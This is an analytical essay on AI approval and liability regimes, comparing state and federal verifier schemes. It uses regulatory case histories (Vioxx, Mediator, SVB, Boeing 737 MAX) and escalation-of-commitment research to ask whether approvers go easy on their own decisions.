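California's SB 813 began close to Ball's idea and then moved far from it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as giving civil immunity for harms caused by certified models. Pillsbury, a law firm, called the protection an affirmative defence, which the developer would have to raise and prove. By May, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill had a weaker rule, under which a court would presume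 that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators later removed the presumption as well.

The governor signed what remained of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. It gives developers no immunity and no presumption in their favour. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit of a system to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The clause doesn't require the developer to have passed the audit, so the workers could presumably use a bad audit just as the developer could use a good one.

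No developer in California has to hire a verifier, and failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a company liable. The state has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for choosing verifiers. Verifiers may take payment from the companies they assess as long as it doesn't depend on the result. A company could still drop a strict verifier the following year, so a jury has good reason to treat the audit only as evidence.

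Connecticut's consumer protection department will approve up to five verifiers for a pilot that runs from July 2027 to June 2030, under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) has since replaced the section on the pilot with substantially similar provisions in a second act.

Under the first act, a developer can present its model's verification to a jury only if a private party sues for personal injury or property damage and the harm falls within the scope that the state approved for that verification. Legislators did not specify how much weight the jury should give the verification. A developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. When the attorney general or a state agency brings a case, verification is inadmissible and provides no defence.

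Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the verifier model and once had Ball as a fellow, describes the benefit as "evidentiary support". The limit on scope could matter more than that description implies. If the state had approved a verification only for jobs lasting up to an hour, the developer could not use it to defend itself over a failure on the fourth day. If the approved scope were "electrical accidents", the developer could cite the verification, and the workers would have to persuade the jury that the tests were too short.

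The Great American AI Act draft would instead protect verifiers, which large developers would have to hire and the Commerce Department's testing centre would license. A verifier would be immune from lawsuits if a catastrophic risk of a model it had audited came about. The threshold for such a risk is almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act. The only exception to the immunity is for deaths and serious injuries caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

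Obernolte and Trahan offer developers no similar protection in their verification scheme, and they expressly preserve remedies under state common law. This almost reverses Ball's trade, since developers must accept the audit and get no protection in return. Mollenkamp, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the "aggressive auditing regime". Immunity for verifiers might encourage cautious firms to take on the role, because liability for one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But it would also remove the fear of a lawsuit over the disasters that the audits are meant to prevent.

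Connecticut's scheme and the federal draft, like the FRONTIER Act, would still leave public officials to judge their own choices of verifier. Connecticut's department can drop a verifier if a verified model causes the kind of harm the checks were meant to prevent and the fault lies in the verifier's methods. The federal draft would require the testing centre's director to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified fell short on catastrophic risk. A lawsuit by an injured person would at least let someone outside the office examine the methods it had accepted.

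### Slow, inexpert and dependent on someone suing

The slowness of courts is a weak reason to stop them awarding damages, since workers' injuries will still matter when the model that caused them is obsolete. It is a stronger reason not to let courts control urgent corrections. Critics point to cases like SeaWorld's. A developer might replace its model ten times in the four years such a case can take, so a verdict could concern a system that nobody uses any more. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, although they may hesitate when the technical evidence is thin.

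Judges and juries also know less about AI than an approver's staff do. Each side can hire experts, and a judge can appoint a neutral one, but most people who understand frontier models well have worked for a developer or hope to. A specialist tribunal might build up knowledge over time. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, where special masters decide claims and victims don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. Connecticut has asked a working group to propose a technology court for disputes over AI and data privacy, with a report due by February 2027.

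The most damaging objection may be that courts hear only the cases people bring. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined 1984 records from New York hospitals, estimated that fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. People harmed by AI may be even less likely to sue, because they may not know that a model was involved. The workers would probably find a lawyer, but a shopkeeper with one thawed freezer might not bother. Class actions and suits by attorneys general can cover some of these losses, but a regulator that waited for verdicts to identify dangerous models would still miss most of the harm.

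But a single lawsuit can find what a regulator has missed. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 after the ignition switch in her Chevrolet Cobalt slipped out of position and cut the engine's power. The federal road safety regulator had considered investigating such cars in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times. Her parents' lawyer had the power to demand documents and question engineers under oath, and an engineer working for the lawyer discovered that General Motors had redesigned the switch without changing its part number. The family settled in September 2013. The following February, General Motors began recalling what came to be about 2.6 million cars, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The regulator had not approved the Cobalt before sale, so it had no approval to defend, but it still failed to see the pattern.

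## Whether approvers go easy on their own decisions: experiments and drugs

The Chevrolet Cobalt case shows that an agency can miss a danger even when it has no decision of its own to protect, so a slow response is weak evidence of self-review bias. Experiments and bank records are better evidence, because researchers can compare people who made a decision with people who inherited it. The drug cases are less clear-cut but more closely resemble AI approval.

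### How an old decision can affect a new one

In the invented case, the official who chose the one-hour tests may blame the distributor for the accident in order to keep believing the tests were a competent choice. Psychologists call this self-justification, and people often do it without noticing.

Or the official may see that the tests were too short but keep quiet for fear of what colleagues, ministers and the press would think. That fear has some basis. In three experiments with 3,888 participants, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021, *Staying the Course*) found that observers trust people who stick with a course of action even when its prospects are poor.

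An honest official with no reputation to lose may still interpret new evidence in light of the earlier judgement, and some of this is reasonable. Suppose the January tests left the official 95 per cent sure that the model was sound, and an accident like September's is three times as likely with a faulty model as with a sound one. The official should now put the chance of a fault at about 14 per cent, while an outsider who began at 50 per cent should put it at 75 per cent. They disagree only because their initial estimates differed. The official is biased if they treat the accident as weaker evidence than it is.

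People do seem to go easy on their own decisions. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) tested how people handle bad news about decisions they made themselves. It found no bias in which information people looked for, but it did find bias in how they judged that information. Giving an approver more data might therefore help less than hoped.

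A new official has no earlier decision of their own to justify, but may share the agency's opinions. In two experiments reported in *Preference-based escalation* (2009), Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey found that people who preferred a failing option kept backing it about as strongly whether or not they had chosen it themselves. An outside investigator who also thought one-hour tests were good enough might defend them just as stubbornly.

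### An experiment with a failing investment

In the best-known experiment on this subject, from 1976, Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive at a struggling company. Half decided which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research and development, while the other half read that somebody else had decided. The students then saw results for the next five years. The chosen division had done worse than the other one in some versions and better in others. Everyone then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

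Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave the same division 64.8 per cent of the new money, or about $13 million. Those whose choice had succeeded gave it 46 per cent, or about $9.2 million. The pattern was weaker among students who had inherited the choice. Staw called this tendency to put more into a failing decision *escalation of commitment* and explained it as an attempt to prove the first decision right.

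It is less clear that the students made a mistake. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, pointed out that the students had too little information to work out which division would earn more in future, so a reasonable person could have backed either. They then repeated the experiment with decisions about advertising and product design. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, they found little sign of escalation. In the first, students whose choice had failed reinvested 57.8 per cent, and those whose choice had succeeded reinvested 58.8 per cent. But all of these students had made the first choice themselves, so the experiments didn't test whether responsibility matters.

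Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers tested that in Economics and Business Review (2021), using Staw's scenario in Polish. Their 365 participants put more money into successful divisions than failing ones, and who had made the first choice made no detectable difference. But the study left out a step in which Staw's students had to justify their first choice in writing. Approvers usually have to write down their reasons, so Staw's version may be closer to their position.

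More recent results are mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) partly supports Staw's findings. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their methods before collecting data. A 2012 meta-analysis of many earlier studies, by Sleesman and colleagues, found that people responsible for the first decision tend to escalate more. But a meta-analysis can overstate an effect if journals mostly publish the experiments that found it. The effect is probably real in some settings, but we shouldn't expect every approver to show it.

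### What happens when somebody new takes over

A bank manager who approved a loan and an approver who granted a licence share some reasons to defend their decisions. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. After senior executives left, the banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. Loan losses did not predict departures, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose because banks dismissed managers whose loans had gone wrong.

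However, new managers have their own reasons to be pessimistic. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri, 2019) studied 79 changes of chief executive at Indian government-owned banks, where chiefs retire at a fixed age regardless of the bank's condition. In the new chiefs' first quarter, provisions for bad loans rose by 8.5 per cent relative to income. Lending then fell by about 7 per cent over the transition year.

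Share prices fell by 1.7 per cent around the first results, though investors should have welcomed them if the newcomers had only been revealing the truth. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the new chiefs were protecting themselves from blame for their predecessors' loans. A separate AI investigator could have a similar incentive, since missing a fault might hurt it far more than being harsh about somebody else's approval.

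A third bank study may be the most useful for designing an agency. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) uses the internal records of a multinational bank in Argentina. Each loan officer managed a set of companies and graded how likely they were to repay, so a low grade reflected badly on the officer who gave it. The bank usually moved companies to a new officer after about three years.

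At the end of an officer's second year with a company, companies with either of the top two grades defaulted at about the same rate, once the researchers took account of other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when a successor was likely to arrive soon, the difference in default rates was 28 percentage points. Officers who ended up keeping their companies also became more candid, so the prospect of a successor was enough to change how they graded. They had good reason to be candid, because bad news did two to four times as much damage to an officer's career when a successor uncovered it.

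An AI agency could copy this fairly cheaply by moving each licence to a different team after a set period, but a team in the same agency might not be independent enough. In *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009), participants took over a failing decision from somebody else, and those first asked to imagine that person's thoughts and feelings put more money into it. The three experiments had only 55, 54 and 33 participants, so they are suggestive at best. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tried separating first and later decisions in a working organisation and found that this reduced escalation only under some conditions.

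A job can also make people defensive about a decision they never made. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, J. Scott Armstrong, who also worked on the advertising experiments, describes a role-play about a company selling a dangerous drug. None of the 57 groups in the standard version agreed to take the drug off the market, and 79 per cent took active steps to keep it there. They were playing company managers, who have profits to protect, so the result is weak direct evidence about regulators. But it is a reason to doubt that new staff will behave differently if their office still has the same job and the same bosses.

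This evidence applies only loosely to agencies. Students with imaginary money have no careers at stake, and bankers, unlike agencies, don't have to publish their reasons or face advisory committees, journalists and Congress. But agencies could be even more prone to standing by a bad decision, because an approver can support a failing choice by doing nothing, whereas Staw's students had to spend money to support one.

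### Reputation can make an agency strict or lenient

Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, thinks the agency does much of what it does to keep the respect of audiences including doctors, patients, companies and Congress. Its reputation grew greatly after one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide in the early 1960s. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in other countries, and from then on the agency earned respect by being cautious before approval.

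The same reputation can cause trouble once a drug is on sale, because withdrawing the drug shows doctors that the FDA's examination missed something, while leaving it on sale risks a much bigger scandal. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that concern for reputation makes the agency stringent under some conditions and more accommodating under others. He said it had been more accommodating, at least until recently, in overseeing drugs already on sale.

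A theory that can explain both strictness and leniency is hard to prove wrong unless it predicts when each will happen. One plausible prediction is that an agency will defend an approval while the harm is little known and turn against it once the harm becomes public. If so, publishing AI incident reports would change the approver's incentives, even if the approver remained in charge of the response.

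### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck marketed as gentler on the stomach than older drugs, in May 1999. In 2000 Merck gave the FDA the results of a trial with about 8,000 arthritis patients. Those on Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them.

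In February 2001 the FDA's outside advisers recommended telling doctors about the result. The FDA and Merck then negotiated the wording of a new label, which appeared in April 2002. On September 30, 2004, Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide. In a trial that did include a placebo group, the drug had roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the difference emerged after 18 months of use.

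David Graham, an epidemiologist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, had meanwhile studied the medical records of a large health insurer. He found that people on high doses of Vioxx were 3.7 times as likely to have a heart attack or die suddenly as people on a competing drug. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *FDA's Drug Safety System Fails to Protect Public*, the FDA suggested softening his conclusions to match those of the Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx.

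In November 2004 Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that when a safety problem emerged later, the first reaction of the officials who had approved the drug was "almost always one of denial, rejection and heat". Graham saw an inherent conflict of interest in letting the same people approve drugs and recall them. At the same hearing, Sandra Kweder, the deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, argued that the FDA had taken the heart risk seriously and acted as the evidence developed. Senior officials treated the argument over Graham's paper as normal scientific review.

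Graham had worked inside the system for years, but he was also a party to the dispute. Others made the same complaint about the FDA. Government Executive's *Bitter Pill* (2005) explained that only the Office of New Drugs, not the Office of Drug Safety, could issue warnings or remove drugs. Curt Furberg, an epidemiologist at Wake Forest University, said people who had approved a drug took later safety problems as criticism.

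Another dispute that year is a better test, because the safety office turned out to be right. Andrew Mosholder, also of the Office of Drug Safety, concluded that antidepressants increased suicidal behaviour in children. FDA managers kept Mosholder from presenting that conclusion to an advisory meeting in February 2004, saying the trial data needed reclassifying first. Outside experts reclassified the data, the result held up, and in October the FDA ordered its strongest warning. The managers' reason was defensible, but doctors waited about eight months for the warning. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* notes that the drugs prompted House hearings before the Senate took up Vioxx.

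It's less obvious that an unbiased agency would have withdrawn Vioxx. In February 2005, after the placebo results came out, the FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 15 in favor of letting Merck sell the drug again with restrictions. The New York Times then found that ten of the 32 advisers had consulted for companies making drugs of this type, and that without them the vote would have gone the other way. The advisers had no approval of their own to defend, but some had other conflicts of interest.

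### The reports of 2006 and the reform of 2007

*Drug Safety*, a March 2006 report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, found that the FDA had no clear process for deciding what to do about safety problems after approval. The safety office's role was vague, and its managers did not systematically track what happened to its recommendations. The office and its predecessors had gone through eight directors in ten years. An agency could have all of these serious faults without anyone defending an old decision.

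GAO also found that the FDA lacked the authority to make companies study most drugs further once they were on sale, and suggested that Congress consider expanding that authority.

The Institute of Medicine, a body of medical experts that advises the government, described tension between the office that approved drugs and the office that monitored them in a September report requested by the FDA. It recommended giving the two offices joint authority over safety decisions after approval. It also wanted safety staff on the team reviewing each new drug, so that they would know the product before problems arose. Managed Healthcare Executive (2006) reported that the Institute also called for more epidemiologists and a chief scientist.

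The Institute preferred this to a separate agency because whoever judges a drug's harms also has to weigh its benefits. Officials who looked only at injuries might withdraw a drug that many patients needed. An AI investigator that looked only at accidents could make the same mistake if it had the power to suspend models, but not if it could only explain accidents and make recommendations.

In 2005, Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd proposed a bill to further separate drug approval from later safety oversight. It would have created a new FDA centre for drugs already on sale, with its own power to demand studies, change labels and withdraw products. The centre would have stayed inside the FDA but reported directly to the commissioner instead of the director responsible for approvals. Congress never passed the bill, and in 2007 the Senate narrowly rejected a Grassley amendment to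 strengthen the safety office's authority.

Congress gave the FDA new powers in September 2007. The agency could require companies to run studies after approval, order safety changes to labels, and impose conditions on how doctors prescribed or pharmacies dispensed a risky drug. It could also seek fines from companies that refused. Congress told the agency to build a system for searching the medical records of 100 million people for signs of harm, so that it would depend less on doctors' reports.

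Legislators therefore treated the delays mainly as a problem of weak powers and poor data. The office that approved drugs stayed in charge of most decisions about them. The Associated Press' *FDA Yet to Institute Post-Vioxx Recommendations* (2009) reported that, according to GAO, the FDA had made some changes but had still not restructured its staff as experts had advised in 2006.

The diabetes drug Avandia later showed that safety staff can be too harsh. Some FDA safety reviewers, including Graham, wanted it off the market because earlier studies suggested that it caused heart attacks. In 2010 the FDA kept it on sale but restricted it severely, while European regulators suspended it. Outside researchers then re-examined the main trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013. If the safety staff had made the decision, patients would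 have lost a drug whose risk now looks much smaller.

### Mediator in France

France offers stronger evidence that an agency can protect its own approvals. The drug company Servier sold Mediator there from 1976 to 2009 to treat people with diabetes or high blood fats, though doctors often prescribed it for weight loss. Mediator damaged heart valves, as did fenfluramine, a chemically related appetite suppressant that companies withdrew in 1997 for that reason. About five million people took Mediator, and estimates of the deaths range from about 500 to 2,000.

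Doctors warned the French regulator about Mediator in the late 1990s, but the agency kept the drug on sale for another decade. Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, collected cases of heart-valve disease among patients who had taken it and pressed the agency until it acted in November 2009.

The health minister then asked the General Inspectorate of Social Affairs, which examines public bodies for French ministers, to investigate. Its inspectors reported in January 2011 that the regulator could have withdrawn Mediator as early as 1999. They blamed Servier for misleading officials about what kind of drug Mediator was, but they also criticised the regulator. Its officials treated withdrawal as an exceptional step and a kind of retraction by the committee that had approved the drug, and they tended to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

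The remark about retraction comes closer to showing self-review bias than anything GAO published about the FDA. But the inspectors also found that the agency was too close to the industry, and some of the experts it relied on had financial ties to drug companies. Industry influence alone would have led to much the same behavior, so it is hard to know how much of the ten-year delay came from self-review bias.

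It took outsiders to establish all this. The inspectors reported to the minister, not the regulator. In 2021 a Paris court fined Servier €2.7 million and the regulator €303,000. France replaced the regulator with a new agency and tightened its conflict-of-interest rules, but it kept approval and safety monitoring in the same institution.

### Approvers that found fault with themselves

Makena, a drug to prevent premature births, is the best counterexample from the FDA, because the centre that approved it later sought its withdrawal. In the second trial, of about 1,700 women, 11.0 per cent of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, against 11.5 per cent of those on a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At a hearing in October 2022, outside advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal.

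Makena is an unusually easy case for self-criticism, however. The approval was conditional, so the centre could ask for withdrawal without admitting that it had been wrong in 2011. An AI approver could also make its first licences provisional. If the January licence had covered jobs of up to an hour, with longer jobs to follow after more evidence, the official who chose the tests could have restricted the model in September without much embarrassment.

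The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, went further in criticising itself after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on March 10, 2023. The Fed had been the bank's main federal supervisor. Seven weeks after the collapse, Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review in which he found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Fed also released confidential documents, so outsiders could check some of the conclusions.

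Barr had taken office only in July 2022, and the review partly blamed looser rules and gentler supervision from before his term. That fits the bank studies, in which newcomers were more willing to report their predecessors' mistakes. This finding also helped Barr's case for stricter rules. Michelle Bowman, another Fed board member, objected that the review was too limited and called for an independent one.

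GAO published preliminary findings on the same day as Barr's review, and the Fed's inspector general was also preparing a report. A lenient review by Barr would have looked bad beside a harsh one from either of them. Like the Argentine loan officers, Barr had reason to report bad news before someone else did. The example shows that an institution can criticise itself severely, but not that it would do so if nobody else were reviewing the same events.

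### Telling bias apart from weak powers and thin data

An agency might leave a dangerous product on sale because it doesn't want to admit a mistake, because the law doesn't let it act, or because it doesn't know enough. These causes need different remedies. A separate reviewer could reduce the bias against admitting mistakes, but it would be just as limited as the approver if neither could demand a new trial.

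The FDA's weak powers explain part of the Vioxx delay. Before 2007 the agency had to negotiate label changes, and its main threat was to withdraw the drug, which would have been hard to justify on the evidence of 2001. But weak powers don't explain why managers wanted Graham's conclusions softened, since the agency didn't need a new law to let an epidemiologist publish a finding.

Limited data was probably at least as important. Suppose a doctor has 50 patients on a drug, and one in 100 of them would have a heart attack each year anyway. That is one heart attack every two years on average. If the drug doubled the risk, the average would rise to one a year, and the doctor would almost certainly not notice. Yet among a million patients, the drug would cause 10,000 extra heart attacks a year. A drug that causes a very rare disease is easier to catch, because even a few cases look strange. The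 Mediator delay is therefore harder to excuse than the Vioxx one, since the kind of heart-valve damage Mediator caused was uncommon and doctors had already linked it to a related drug.

Money and deadlines also make it harder to tell whether approvers go easy on their own decisions. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, calculated that reviews of new drugs then grew from 53 per cent of the drug centre's budget to 74 per cent by 2002, when the Office of Drug Safety had 6 per cent. An office with so little money would miss problems even if everybody welcomed its findings.

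The fees also came with deadlines. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes research by Carpenter and colleagues in which drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. Those drugs had not looked inherently riskier than others, and Carpenter blamed the pressure to decide. FDA officials disputed the data. If Carpenter is right, some of what looks like reluctance to correct mistakes may instead be the result of deadlines causing more mistakes.

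To isolate the bias, researchers would have to compare how quickly officials act on products they approved with how quickly they act on similar products their predecessors approved, given the same evidence and legal powers. The bank studies come close to that, but the drug cases don't. Mosholder's case is still fairly telling, because the FDA already had the data and needed no new power to let an employee present a conclusion.

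An AI approver could get better data than a drug regulator, because a developer can search its logs for every job in which a model lost track of a live line. But someone has to be able to demand those logs. In the invented case, the developer told nobody about the two near misses in July, so even an impartial approver could not have acted on them before the workers were burned. After September the approver has the evidence and the power to suspend the model, and its attachment to the one-hour tests could then affect its decision.

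## Whether approvers go easy on their own decisions: the Boeing 737 MAX

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, was in much the same position as the approver in the invented case during the 19 weeks between two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. It had approved the aircraft in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and the FAA let the rest keep flying. A second crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

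### How the FAA approved the aircraft

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing applied to amend the existing certificate. It mainly had to show that the parts it had changed met current rules. For each area of the design, Boeing wrote a plan listing the rules that applied and how its engineers would prove that the design met them, and someone then had to accept that proof.

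That person often worked for Boeing. Congress lets the FAA delegate this work to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA while the manufacturer pays them. At first the FAA delegated 28 of 87 plans to Boeing's staff, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Delegation spares the FAA from hiring a specialist for every part of an aircraft, but it weakens the argument that an approver already knows the product when something goes wrong, because much of that knowledge stays with the company.

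The FAA knew particularly little about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down on its own, so that the aircraft would feel like the older model and airlines could spend less on training. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a false reading from that sensor could cause it to push the nose down in normal flight.

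Boeing first told the FAA staff who set training requirements that the MCAS software would operate only "way" outside normal flight. It later changed the software so that it could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, about four times as far and act at lower speeds. According to Courthouse News, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA engineers responsible for certification did not hear about the changes, although FAA staff involved in test flights did. The FAA had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

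In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would react to this kind of fault within four seconds. Congressional investigators found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

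### The risk estimate after the first crash

On Lion Air Flight 610, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew recovered after a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. They didn't record this step in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know it had worked.

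The FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7, FlightGlobal reported. The directive reminded pilots of the existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves on its own, but it did not mention MCAS. Canada adopted the directive and was the only country at the time to also require new procedures and extra crew training, according to Transport Canada's *Leading to the return to service of the Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2020). The FAA had already decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS, so the remaining decision was whether the aircraft could fly in the meantime.

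On December 3, FAA staff estimated the risk with the agency's standard method, which multiplies the number of times a fault is expected to occur over the life of a fleet by the chance that it will cause a crash. Multiplying that by the number of people on board gives an estimate of deaths. For the MAX, the staff assumed that the future fleet would have 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated wrongly.

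The estimate was 15.4 fatal accidents and more than 2,900 deaths over the fleet's life if Boeing never fixed the software. The House committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 45. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said he knew of no other certified airliner with such an estimate.

Yet the same figures could make a short wait look fairly safe. Over 30 years, 4,800 aircraft would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 accidents would be about one per 9,400. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. Even if all 387 aircraft in service by March had flown from December to July, the total would have been only about 226 aircraft-years. If the risk were spread evenly, the chance of another crash before the fix would have been about 1 in 40.

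That chance depended heavily on the pilots. If one crew in ten failed to respond correctly, the chance would rise to about one in five. When the analysts made their estimate, investigators knew of two crews who had faced the fault. One had crashed and the other had recovered with a third pilot's help. If only one crew in 100 failed, two such flights would have about a 2 per cent chance of at least one crash.

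Two flights are a small sample, and an unfair one, because the crash drew attention to the fault and the November directive should have helped later crews. But the FAA assumed pilots would respond correctly when it approved the aircraft, and it made much the same assumption when it judged whether the aircraft could stay in service. The approver in the invented case would do something similar if it used another one-hour test to decide whether the model was safe after September.

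The method made this kind of overconfidence easier. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review by outside experts, found that the FAA gave its staff no explicit guidance on how uncertainty in the results should affect their decisions. Managers therefore received a single figure, 15.4, for an estimate that could reasonably have been several times higher.

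### The decision to keep flying

An FAA review board in Seattle considered the estimate on December 11, and the MAX stayed in service. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, later told congressional staff that the agency had decided the software changes could wait. He said he had not known the details of the risk estimate. The FAA would not tell the committee which of its other senior officials had known about it.

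In January 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing also began reviewing its own certification of MCAS. Its draft report of February 8 found that Boeing had broken no rules. The staff noted some of the assumptions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted, and listed them as opportunities for improvement that did "not require corrective action". An FAA employee opened and printed the draft the day after the second crash, but the FAA never completed it.

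This is probably the clearest sign of self-review bias in the case, but it also has a more innocent explanation. The staff were checking whether Boeing had followed the rules, and perhaps it had. An aircraft can meet every rule and still be dangerous if the rules are based on a poor assumption. In the invented case, an approver that asked only whether the model had passed its tests would also find nothing wrong.

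Bahrami had not approved the MAX himself. He had left the FAA in 2013 for a trade group that represents Boeing and other aircraft companies, and he returned four months after the agency certified the plane. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one-off". Even after the second crash, he told congressional staff that what the FAA had learned about MCAS after the first one had not raised serious concerns for him, because the design relied on pilots to step in. His response is consistent with the experiments in which people who agreed with a decision defended it about as strongly as those who had made it. It could also reflect sympathy for the industry, and his case is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

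Some people inside the FAA were more cautious. On March 1, nine days before the second crash, the official responsible for MAX training standards told Boeing that the written material it planned to use might not be enough on its own to train pilots on the revised software.

### Who grounded the aircraft first

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on a Sunday, six minutes after take-off. On Monday China grounded the MAX, and the FAA told other countries that the aircraft could keep flying. Britain, France, Germany, Australia and the European Union's safety agency grounded it on Tuesday. That evening the FAA's acting head said that its data showed "no systemic performance issues". Canada grounded the MAX on Wednesday, March 13, and the FAA followed at three o'clock that afternoon.

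The regulators acted in roughly the order one would expect if attachment to the original approval caused the delay. The FAA, which had done the main certification work, acted last. Europe and Canada had accepted the FAA's certificate after more limited checks, so they had less of their own work to defend.

But other motives could also explain the order in which countries grounded the aircraft. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner. Airbus, Boeing's main rival, is European. These motives don't explain Australia's or Singapore's decision, and every country that grounded the aircraft disrupted its own airlines. But the FAA had more at stake than the others because grounding the MAX would hurt a major American manufacturer. Even an official with no role in the approval would have had that reason to wait.

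The authorities also seem to have required different amounts of evidence. China acted on the similarity between two crashes of a new aircraft within five months, while the FAA wanted flight data. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the FAA had some data by Monday, but the raw data were difficult to compare with Lion Air's records, and early information about the aircraft's configuration suggested that MCAS might not be involved. On Wednesday morning, Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flight paths matched. Wreckage also showed that the wing flaps had been up, the position in which MCAS operates. Bahrami then immediately told the acting head to ground the fleet.

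The disagreement inside the FAA is more revealing than the order in which countries grounded the plane. According to Wallace's *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*, engineers in the Seattle office that oversaw Boeing recommended grounding the aircraft while investigators looked into the second crash. Senior officials at headquarters and in Seattle chose to wait. One engineer drafted an estimate that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's limit, but nobody completed it or sent it to managers for review because detailed flight data were missing.

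People who worked close to the original approval wanted to act first. If attachment to that decision were the main cause of the delay, one might expect them to have been more reluctant than others. The inspector general found that the FAA had followed its usual process in waiting for data, but considered that process outdated. The amount of evidence the FAA required may have contributed more to the delay than any such attachment.

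The FAA's handling of another Boeing aircraft, the 787, gives a further reason for doubt. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s failed within about ten days, and the FAA grounded the fleet within a day of the second failure. It had approved the design only 17 months earlier, and nobody had died. So the FAA could act quickly against its own approval when the evidence was a burnt battery that engineers could examine, although Japanese airlines had already stopped flying the aircraft.

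### What each inquiry could find

Indonesia's transport safety committee led the investigation of the Lion Air crash. In its final report, published in October 2019, it attributed the crash to many causes, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, information missing from the manual, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the actions of the crew. The investigators found that photographs meant to document the replacement sensor's installation showed a different aircraft. They were well placed to find the maintenance errors, but they depended on Boeing and American officials for much of the evidence about certification.

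The NTSB, the American accident board, took part in both foreign investigations and examined how Boeing and the FAA had predicted pilots' behaviour. In September 2019 it recommended more realistic testing. Boeing had tested how pilots responded when MCAS moved the stabiliser, but not when a failed sensor was also setting off several other warnings. The board had identified the weak assumption behind both the approval and the December estimate, but its recommendation came six months after the second crash.

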